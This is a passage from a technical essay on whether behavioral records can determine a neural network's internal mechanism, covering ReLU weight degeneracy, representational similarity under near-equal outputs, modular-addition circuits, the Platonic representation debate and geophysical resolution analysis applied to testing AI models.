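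With ReLU networks, preferring the smallest network may not even produce a unique answer. The ramp has two kinks, so no network with a single unit can compute it. Besides the version with two units in a row, two versions have the units side by side, with both units active above their kinks in one version and below them in the other. All three have the smallest possible number of units.

### Changing the representation and the process together

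Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people store mental images as pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements about what the image contains. John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behavior alone can't settle the question, because two theories with different representations can predict the same behavior if they also assume different processes for using them.

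Anderson divides a theory into three steps. An encoding E turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T changes the representation, and a decoding D turns the result into a response. The behavior is therefore DTE, with the steps applied from right to left. Let f translate each representation into one of another kind, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. A rival theory can then use

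E* = fE, T* = fTf⁻¹, D* = Df⁻¹,

and it predicts the same responses, because

D*T*E* = Df⁻¹ · fTf⁻¹ · fE = DTE.

The matrices G and G⁻¹ cancel in the same way in an attention head. The argument requires f to have an inverse, so the new representation must preserve every distinction in the old one.

In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of zeros and ones and turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In the propositional theory, it stores a list of strokes, lengths and angles, and changes the number for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. Both theories predict the same answers and that people take longer when the letter is more tilted.

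Response times can distinguish the picture theory from the propositional theory only when combined with a limit on how fast the elementary operations can run. *Theories of Mental Representation*, a section of an online textbook, presents a 1978 study by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues as a test between the theories. People took longer to shift their attention between two places in a memorized image when the places were farther apart, as one would expect if they were scanning a picture. But a propositional theory can predict the same times if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the picture theory. In the worst case, it must compute f⁻¹, T and f in the time that T alone takes in the picture theory. Anderson conceded that knowledge of the brain might rule out such speeds, but thought that nobody yet knew enough about the brain to do so.

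Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusions Anderson drew from it. The fallacies he listed include the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. The assumption matters because equal behavior is no longer guaranteed if one representation loses a distinction that the other keeps. Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice of theory, and that decisive physiological data could settle it.

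Knowing a neural network's architecture makes the choice of f much more limited. A rival with the same layers must carry out fTf⁻¹ using only operations those layers can perform. Reordering and rescaling units always satisfy this, but most other translations would need additional layers. Response times are less useful than they are for people, because a standard transformer runs all its layers for every word, however easy the word is to predict. Recorded activations, the counterpart of Anderson's physiological data, can distinguish models that behave the same way, as they did for the feedback system and its feed-forward twin that He and colleagues built.

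### When outputs are only approximately known

Now suppose that the observer knows the architecture and has an output for every input, but each output may be slightly wrong. One would hope that a small error in the function leads to only a small error in the weights. Mathematicians call this inverse stability. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, define it as follows. Let R(Γ) be the function that a network with weights Γ computes. For any Γ and any function g that the architecture can compute, there must be weights Φ that compute g and satisfy

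‖Φ − Γ‖ ≤ s·‖g − R(Γ)‖^α,

where ‖Φ − Γ‖ is the largest difference between corresponding weights, and s and α are fixed positive numbers. The definition only asks for some suitable Φ, so reordered and rescaled copies do no harm.

Small changes to a network's weights make small changes to its function. But Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) proved in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the converse, called inverse stability, fails for all common activation functions when functions are compared only by their outputs. This holds at any depth if the first hidden layer has at least three units. They constructed a sequence of networks whose outputs shrink to zero on a bounded set of inputs, while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit.

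A ReLU network with one input and two hidden units, adapted from an example by Berner and colleagues, behaves like this:

f(x) = k·ReLU(x + 1/k²) − k·ReLU(x).

For k = 100, the output is 0 up to x = −0.0001. It then rises with slope 100, reaches 100 · 0.0001 = 0.01 at x = 0, and stays there. The function is therefore always within 0.01 of the constant function 0, which a network with all-zero weights computes. But the slope changes by 100 at each of the two kinks, and each kink needs its own unit. The sizes of that unit's incoming and outgoing weights must multiply to 100, so at least one of them must be 10 or more, however we rescale the unit. For k = 1,000,000, the output never exceeds one millionth, but some weight must be at least 1,000.

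If outputs may be off by 0.01, an observer can't distinguish the first of these networks from one that does nothing. Comparing slopes would reveal the difference, since the first has a slope of 100 where the other is flat.

However, Berner and colleagues show that two networks can have nearly the same slopes everywhere and still need very different weights. Suppose that two hidden units both compute ReLU(x₁) and the output adds them, giving 2·ReLU(x₁). Now change the function slightly, to

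2·ReLU(x₁) + 0.001·ReLU(x₂).

No slope has changed by more than 0.001. But a network with only two hidden units must now compute the whole first term with one unit and the second term with the other. The second unit's weight from x₁ must fall from 1 to 0, so a tiny change in the function requires a different split of the computation between the units.

Berner and colleagues then prove inverse stability for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, under three restrictions. Each unit's largest incoming weight must be equal in size to its largest outgoing weight. No two units may have incoming weights in the same proportions. The weights from two chosen inputs must all be positive, which excludes units whose incoming weights point in opposite directions. If the slopes of two such functions differ by at most δ everywhere, the second function has weights within 4√δ of the first network's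 weights, or within 0.04 when δ = 0.0001. Only the third restriction reduces the range of functions that the architecture can compute, and adding two constant inputs and one hidden unit makes up for the loss.

Small errors in a network's outputs can cause large errors in estimated slopes. If an observer compares outputs at two inputs 0.0001 apart, and each output may be off by 0.01, the estimated slope may be off by as much as 0.02/0.0001 = 200, twice the slope in the example with k = 100. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had not yet established comparable stability results for deep ReLU networks.

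### Nearly equal probabilities, different representations

An investigator may care more about a network's representations than its weights. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, if two language models give exactly the same probabilities, a linear map relates their last-layer activations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is still approximately true when the probabilities are only approximately equal.

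Whether two models with similar outputs must also have similar activations depends on how one measures the similarity of their outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each output, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and then averages the result over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small while the two models' activations remain far from any linear relation.

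Their construction rearranges the labels, and a case with four labels and two-dimensional activations shows how. In the first model, the output weights for A, B, C and D have length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each input's activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's output weights. The second model swaps the directions of B and C, for both output weights and activations, and is otherwise identical. In both models, the correct label gets a score of ρ, its two neighbors get 0 and the opposite label gets −ρ.

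With ρ = 10, both models give the correct label a probability above 99.99%, but they divide the remainder differently. For an input with label A, the first model gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and C about 1 in 485 million, and the second model swaps these two probabilities. The differences hardly affect the KL divergence because it weights them by such small probabilities. The divergence is 0.13 for ρ = 3, about 0.0005 for ρ = 10, and approaches zero as ρ grows.

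The activations stay the same throughout, and no linear map converts the first model's activations into the second's. In the first model, the activations for A and C are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which add up to zero. If a linear map converted them into the second model's activations, those would also add up to zero, but they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1).

Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of this kind. As they raised ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. This correlation is 1 when an invertible linear map relates two sets of activations and 0 when they have no linear relation.

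This proves that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. To test that, Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using a last hidden layer with only two dimensions. Images of the same class formed clusters in that layer. In one model, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The two models performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal. The experiment is therefore evidence only that models with equal performance can have different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The difference may also be partly due to the two-dimensional layer, which leaves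 little room for arranging ten clusters.

A guarantee requires a different way of comparing the probabilities. In the example with four labels and ρ = 10, log p(B) − log p(C) for an input with label A is 10 in the first model and −10 in the second. Roeder and colleagues' proof relies on such differences, but the KL divergence gives them almost no weight when both labels are improbable.

Nielsen and colleagues define a distance that counts unlikely labels as much as likely ones. For each label, they scale each model's log-probabilities by their variability, subtract one model's from the other's, and compute the standard deviation of the result across inputs. They repeat this for individual inputs, across labels. The distance is the largest of these standard deviations, apart from two terms with very small weight. If the distance is at most ε and some conditions on the labels and inputs hold,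 the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. This dissimilarity is 0 when the representations match up to a suitable linear map, and it can't exceed 1.

The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, which is far too large for the theorem to apply usefully. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to be separated by smaller distances and to have more similar representations, even where the bound gave no guarantee.

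The new distance also requires much better data. An observer who sees only sampled outputs would need about 22,000 samples on average to see label B once for an input with label A, and about 485 million to see C. A service that reports only the few most likely words may leave out both B and C.

### What each assumption buys back

Each assumption in the table makes something recoverable again, but an investigator needs different evidence to justify each one.

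| Added assumption | What the data can then determine | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the number of states | A sequential machine's complete behavior, from finitely many tests | Knowledge of the machine's design or memory |
| The smallest machine is the true one | One machine for each complete behavior | Inspection of the interior |
| A known ReLU architecture | Under certain conditions, the weights among nearby settings, from finitely many exact outputs | The developer's documents or the model file |
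| Restricted weights and accurate slopes | Approximate weights, for one hidden layer without biases | A convention for choosing among equivalent weights, and precise outputs |
| Accurate log-probabilities for all labels | Approximate last-layer representations, up to a linear map | Access to the full list of scores |

An investigator with better access can get precise outputs and full lists of scores, and the developer may be able to confirm a limit on the system's size. But no behavioral test can count against the preference for the smallest machine. The lamp that counts in fours responds to every button press as the two-state machine would, so only opening the lamp would reveal the other two states.

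## Do trained networks that behave alike compute alike?

We designed the lamps with two and four states to respond alike. Training, rather than a designer, produces a neural network's mechanism. It starts from random weights but might nearly always produce the same mechanism. If so, an investigator could infer the mechanism from the network's behavior and how developers trained it. To test this, researchers train many networks on the same task and compare what happens inside them.

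### Two ways to add on a clock face

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and described two algorithms that give the same answers. Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle of radius 1. In a simpler example with 12 numbers, like the hours on a clock face, the number a has the angle θₐ = 30°·a and the coordinates (cos θₐ, sin θₐ).

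The Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had already found in a trained network, adds the two angles:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b

For 1 + 3, the angles 30° and 90° add up to 120°, which is 4 o'clock. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. The formulas multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention heads can do.

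The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two numbers instead. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies at 60°, at a distance of 0.87 from the center. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies at 240°, at a distance of 0.5. Since 240° is directly opposite 60°, both midpoints are on the same line through the center. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has a line of its own, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Absolute values are enough for that, and two ReLU units can compute one, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If the midpoint has the angle t, then |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, which is the same for opposite points. The score of the answer c is approximately

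|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| · cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. Because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, this distance is zero for them, and every answer scores zero. Trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

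The two algorithms choose the same answers but give them different scores. The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. For a network with constant attention, Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. An observer who sees all the scores, rather than only the chosen answers, therefore has evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

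The algorithm a network learned depended on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how much the attention heads could adapt to the input, from not at all to fully. Networks with little adaptable attention mostly learned Pizza and those with more learned Clock, with a fairly sharp change between the two. This result covers only networks that arranged the numbers in circles, which were 34% of one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

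### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that Clock and Pizza are two circuits for a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each neuron in the network responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Since each circle orders the numbers differently, only the right answer belongs to all the active groups. They predicted that the number of circles would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (59 in the networks above), and trained networks of both types matched the prediction.

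Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that even the circuits are nearly the same. They examined the values that enter the ReLU units after attention. These should form a circle in a Clock network, where all pairs of numbers with the same sum end up at the same point, and fill a disc in a Pizza network, where the midpoints lie at different distances from the center. They found the disc in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of training runs, they also found that neurons in networks with constant attention and in networks with normal attention responded most strongly to nearly the same inputs, mainly pairs of equal or almost equal numbers. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

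That conclusion rests mainly on the first layer after attention. It does not by itself explain why the right answer's score depended on the distance between the numbers much more in one published network than in the other. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where 0 means the distance determines the right answer's score and values near 1 mean it hardly matters. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The networks may therefore share an algorithm and an early representation but differ in later steps.

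### One image, two interiors

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Running a network on every pixel produces the picture, which is a complete record of the network's behavior on that grid. Each hidden unit's activations across the pixels also form a picture, so one can look at the network's internals directly.

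The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors chose parents from 15 images at a time, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, to train a second network with the same layers and random starting weights until it drew a skull that looks identical.

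The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network makes the mouth taller or closes one eye, while such changes in the SGD network only distort the skull.

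The SGD network might contain the same tidy patterns in combinations of units, just as Anderson's f translates one representation into another, so Kumar and colleagues also looked at the main combinations of units and changed the weights in random directions. The difference remained. The evidence is a visual comparison of a few pictures, and it compares SGD with a different search method, not two runs of SGD with each other. But it does show that networks with the same architecture and the same complete behavior can be organized differently inside.

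Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are similarly disorganized. In their example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This could be because GPT-3 has separate circuits for the two cases, or because some words disrupt a single circuit.

### Ten runs of the same recipe

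The most direct test is to retrain the same network and change only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. A test of this kind by He and colleagues used ten runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads. On the task with two names, they looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when swapped in from the other prompt, switch the model's answer in more than 90% of cases.

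All ten models chose the right name 91% to 99% of the time. One head was enough in two of the models, two heads in four, and three heads in three. In the remaining model, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The models with one and five heads were about equally accurate, at 99% and 97%.

These counts depend on the threshold. If a head's success rate rises from 89% to 91%, the count can drop to one even though the mechanism has hardly changed. But the threshold does not explain all the variation, because the best single head switched the answer in 99.4% of cases in one model and in 23.6% in another.

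The circuit also changed within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over that period, the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest sufficient set of heads grew from one to five, changing size twelve times between the checkpoints they examined.

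Slight differences in accuracy can't explain all such results. He and colleagues also trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all reached 100% accuracy. Ten of these networks used two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen used three, and one used four.

Work cited by Hu and colleagues suggests that networks can spread the same algorithm over more components, so the different numbers of heads or units in these circuits don't show that the algorithms differ. The smallest set that passes the test is also not necessarily the whole circuit, since one network may contain several such sets.

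### The same rhythm from different nerve cells

Biologists had found this kind of variation long before. The pyloric network is a group of nerve cells in crabs and lobsters that produces a steady rhythm for the stomach. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. Widely different versions produced virtually indistinguishable rhythms. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of simulated circuits whose cells all fire in the same order. Seven of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

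Simulations of this kind show only what is possible in animals. But *Visualization of currents in neural models with similar behavior* cites measurements in which components of the same identified nerve cell varied two- to sixfold. Changing the conditions can also reveal the differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that injecting current into a network of oscillators can shift their timing and so reveal the strengths of the connections. Like the weights of a neural network, these parameters can differ greatly while the sequence of events that produces the rhythm stays much the same.

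### Evidence for convergence

Other researchers have found much more agreement between networks. The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar features and circuits. For modular addition, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks arranged the numbers in circles, although in one of them, by Zhong and colleagues, most networks did not. For vision, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites work on "Rosetta neurons", units that respond to similar visual concepts in networks with different architectures and training data. It also describes model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and test whether the combination still works. In the original stitching experiments, early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

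Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the broadest claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They argue that as models grow larger, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. Their main evidence comes from comparing which inputs have similar activations in each model. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten images with the closest activations in a vision model and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model. The average share of neighbors that the two lists had in common was higher for more capable language models.

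*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the models converge to. Others doubt the evidence. Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with more images, and the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. A score of 0.135 means that the lists shared a little more than one neighbor in ten on average. In a small collection, the nearest neighbor of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbors grow with the collection, the score stayed stable. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

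Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those in the other, and ranges from 0 to 1. Two things inflate CKA scores. When activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, even unrelated representations score well above 0. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which gives deep models higher scores because they have more pairs of layers to choose from.

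To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images and recomputed the score many times. They took the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and defined the calibrated score as

(observed score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or 0 if this is negative. An observed score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 therefore becomes 0.17. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbor overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore think that models converge on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

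The correction can itself create a misleading trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 for one family of language models, and they could predict this drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend with model size. They consider whether models converge on overall geometry an open question, and attribute much of the dispute to researchers applying criteria of different strength. Identical distances guarantee identical neighbors, but the reverse is not true.

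A high similarity score can arise without training, because similar architectures can make representations similar before the models have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones.

### What the similarity measures can show

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that to assess a claim that models converge, we need to know which differences between them don't count and which inputs the claim covers. For example, if two models count as alike whenever a linear map takes one's activations to the other's, 500 inputs are too few to test the claim in a layer with 1,000 dimensions. There is always a linear map that sends 500 linearly independent activation vectors to any 500 targets, so the fit would be perfect even if the models had nothing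 in common.

| Measure | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbor overlap | The models group the same inputs together | Distances, and distinctions finer than the collection of inputs can test |
| CKA | The overall patterns of similarity between inputs match | Whether the match comes from training, architecture or chance, unless researchers check each |
| Fitted linear map | Weighted sums of one model's activations reproduce the other's | Whether the map works for inputs not used to fit it |
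| Stitching | The later layers can work with the other model's activations after a conversion | How much of the work the conversion does |

None of these measures determines how a network computes its activations. For instance, the two versions of y = x with different kinks would get perfect scores on all four measures in the layer that receives x.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to compare algorithms more directly. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent, and their method estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first identifying it. But their conditions for equivalence are still based on the similarity of representations.

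### Training as prior information

Someone who has only a network's behavior can still use what researchers know about training. Bayes' rule shows how much this adds. For two candidate mechanisms A and B,

P(A | record)/P(B | record) = P(record | A)/P(record | B) × P(A)/P(B).

If A and B produce the same outputs, the first factor on the right is 1, so the odds after seeing the record equal the odds before it. The behavior can rule out other mechanisms, but the odds of A against B depend entirely on how often training produces each.

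In a very small network, we can calculate how much training narrows the possible weights. The network y = bax computes y = 6x whenever ab = 6, so its behavior is consistent with any value of a except zero. Suppose training adjusts a and b in very small steps, and let g be the rate at which the error changes with the product ab. Then a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga. This means a² and b² both change at the rate −2gab, so a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training. If both weights start between −1 and 1, this value also lies between −1 and 1. When training reaches ab = 6, the size of a must therefore be between about 2.35 and 2.55. Its exact value still depends on the initial weights, and a and b may be both positive or both negative.

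Shi and colleagues study linear autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs using only weighted sums. They prove that the training procedure determines whether the distances between activations agree across training runs. The main predictions held in experiments on such models, but several failed in networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions.

What people find simple doesn't reliably predict what training produces, though researchers often describe training as biased toward simple solutions. A network could do modular addition with a single circle, but McCracken and colleagues note that training rarely leads to this. With 59 numbers on one circle, the Clock algorithm would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.994, which leaves almost no margin for error. For the skull, SGD produced a messier interior than the evolved network's, even though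 the same layers could have implemented the tidier one.

A better way to estimate the odds is to train many networks with the same recipe and look inside them. For some features, this gives nearly certain predictions. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' experiments, networks that added the two numbers' representations almost always developed the disc, while those that received them side by side developed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Predictions are much weaker for the number of attention heads. Two heads was the most common result in the ten Pythia runs, but it occurred in only four of them.

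Such an estimate also applies only to networks with a sufficiently similar training history. A study by He and colleagues examined three language models from one family that recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The task required exactly two attention heads in the model with 1.5 billion parameters, but exactly three in both the smaller and the larger model. An outsider who does not know the training data, the settings or when training stopped can't train a comparable sample. A developer who knows all of these and the random seed could in principle repeat the run and obtain the same weights, but would no longer need to infer anything from behavior.

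## Which parts of a mechanism can a given set of tests resolve?

A record that fits many mechanisms may still determine some properties they all share, just as the scale's reading determined the two parcels' total weight. Geophysicists developed resolution analysis to study the Earth's interior. It identifies which quantities a set of measurements determines, and how precisely. Applied to a set of behavioral tests, the same algebra shows which inputs researchers can prove that an AI model uses.

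### Averages that the data determine

Much of what geophysicists know about the deep Earth comes from measurements of the whole planet, such as its mass and the frequencies at which it vibrates after a large earthquake. In 1967 George Backus and Freeman Gilbert proved that if one Earth model exactly fits a finite, independent list of such measurements, an infinite-dimensional set of models does too, however long the list. But Backus and Gilbert (1970) showed that some lists determine the Earth's structure except for fine detail. The models that fit may differ in density at a particular depth but have nearly the same average density over a range of depths.

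A thin rod one meter long shows how this works. Let m(r) be its density at distance r from the left end. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the density along the rod,

dᵢ = ∫ Gᵢ(r) m(r) dr,

where the sensitivity function Gᵢ(r) says how much the density at r contributes to measurement i. Suppose we know only the rod's mass and its moment about the left end, which adds up mass times distance. For the mass, G₁(r) = 1, and for the moment, G₂(r) = r. Now multiply each measurement by a number aᵢ and add the results:

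Σ aᵢdᵢ = ∫ A(r) m(r) dr, where A(r) = Σ aᵢGᵢ(r).

The left side contains only numbers we know, so every density profile that fits the data gives the same value on the right. A(r) is the resolution kernel. We also require it to have unit area,

∫ A(r) dr = 1,

so that a rod with a constant density of 5 gets an average of 5.

If A(r) were a narrow spike at some point r₀, the average would be the density at that point. With only the mass and the moment, A(r) is always a straight line, a₁ + a₂r, and the best we can do for the left end is a line that is high on the left and low on the right. UCSD's *A brief look at resolution analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, measures how far a kernel is from a spike by its spread,

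S = 12 ∫ (r − r₀)² A(r)² dr.

The factor of 12 makes S equal to the kernel's width if the kernel is a box centered on r₀. Using the mass alone gives A(r) = 1. For r₀ = 0, the spread of this kernel is 4, which is more than the length of the rod because the box lies entirely to one side of the target. The smallest possible spread is 1.5, for A(r) = 2.25 − 2.5r. So 2.25 times the mass minus 2.5 times the moment is an average density weighted toward the left end.

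The density at the end remains unknown, because adding any multiple of 6r² − 6r + 1 to the density leaves the mass and the moment unchanged. A positive multiple raises the density at both ends and lowers it in the middle, and a negative multiple does the reverse.

### Sharpness against precision

Sharper kernels usually make the result more sensitive to measurement error. If the mass and the moment have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the error in the average has standard deviation σ√(a₁² + a₂²).

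| Kernel for the left end | Spread | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0σ |
| 1.9 − 1.8r | 1.7 | 2.6σ |
| 2.25 − 2.5r | 1.5 | 3.4σ |

To choose a compromise, Backus and Gilbert minimize a combination of spread and variance (the square of the error). Both are quadratic in the multipliers. The spread is a·S·a for a matrix S with entries 12 ∫ (r − r₀)² GᵢGⱼ dr, and the variance is a·E·a, where E contains the variances of the measurements. With M = S + λE and uᵢ = ∫ Gᵢ dr, the task is to minimize a·M·a while keeping a·u = 1, and the solution is

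a = M⁻¹u / (u·M⁻¹u).

A larger λ favors precision over sharpness. The middle row of the table comes from λ = 0.1 with σ = 1. *Backus-Gilbert Generalized Inverse and the Trade Off of Resolution and Variance*, a set of lecture slides from the Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, explains that a broad average is more precise than a sharp one because it draws on more measurements, whose errors partly cancel.

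Masters and Gubbins (2003), in *On the resolution of density within the Earth*, applied the method to the frequencies of about 850 of the Earth's vibrations. At 2,000 kilometers from the center, these data determine the density, averaged over about 270 kilometers, to within 0.5%. Much smaller errors typically required averaging over a distance greater than the Earth's radius. Masters and Gubbins also estimated that the density jumps by 0.82 ± 0.18 tonnes per cubic meter at the boundary of the inner core, more than earlier calculations had assumed. The averages hardly depended on which of five Earth models they started from, and the method correctly recovered a 10% density increase built into simulated data.

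An investigator may need an average that no combination of the sensitivity functions reproduces, such as the average density of the rod's left half, which requires a box-shaped kernel. Mag, Zaroli and Koelemeijer (2025), in *Bridging the gap between SOLA and deterministic linear inferences*, recall another result by Backus: data alone provide no information about nearly all such quantities, because the unknown can change in ways that give them any value without affecting the measurements. Limiting the overall size of the unknown makes these quantities partly recoverable. If the rod has a mass of 1 and a moment of 0.5, and we assume that its mean squared density is at most 1.25, then the average density of the left half must lie between 0.75 and 1.25. The reliability of this range depends on that assumption.

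### The resolution matrix

If the unknown is a finite list of numbers, a matrix replaces the kernel. Write the data as d = Gm + n, where n is the measurement error. To get an estimate, multiply the data by G⁺, the pseudoinverse of G, which selects the smallest solution when several fit equally well. (Its formula is Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹ if the rows of G are independent.) Then

estimate = G⁺d = G⁺Gm + G⁺n.

The matrix R = G⁺G is the resolution matrix. Apart from the error, the estimate equals R times the truth. For the two parcels on one scale, G = [1, 1] and

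R = ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]],

where each inner bracket is a row. If the parcels weigh 3 and 1 kilograms, the estimate is (2, 2), because each row of R reports the average of both weights. If R were the identity matrix, each estimate would equal the true value apart from error. Menke (2014), in *Resolution and Covariance in Generalized Least Squares Inversion*, cautions that a row describes a true average only if its entries add up to 1. The columns of R show how a single true value spreads over the estimates.

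*Resolution analysis*, an online geophysics course, gives a small example that amounts to weighing two parcels together and a third alone. These readings determine the third parcel's weight, but only the combined weight of the first two. Weighing all three together adds no information, because the result is the sum of the two earlier readings.

R depends on G but not on the readings, so we can calculate it before taking any measurements. Mag and colleagues suggest using this to plan where to collect data. Evaluators could plan tests of AI models in the same way.

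### Which inputs does a model use?

Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video. The models watched a droplet fall past a ruler and had to report its speed. The correct speed is the product of three inputs: the number of pixels the droplet moves per frame, the number of millimeters per pixel according to the ruler, and the number of frames per second. Khanbayov and colleagues describe a model's answer by the formula

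π(v) = κ · v₁^θ₁ · v₂^θ₂ · v₃^θ₃,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the inputs and κ is a constant. They call such a rule a log-linear policy. The exponents θ say how strongly the answer depends on each input. A model that measures correctly has θ = (1, 1, 1), one that ignores the ruler has θ₂ = 0, and one that always reports the same speed has θ = (0, 0, 0).

In each test, the evaluators multiply the inputs by known factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ and divide the new answer by the old one. The constant and the original inputs cancel, so the logarithm of this ratio is

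log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃.

Every test therefore measures a weighted sum of the exponents. If each row of a design matrix U contains the logarithms of one test's factors, the record is log r = Uθ, and U plays the role of G.

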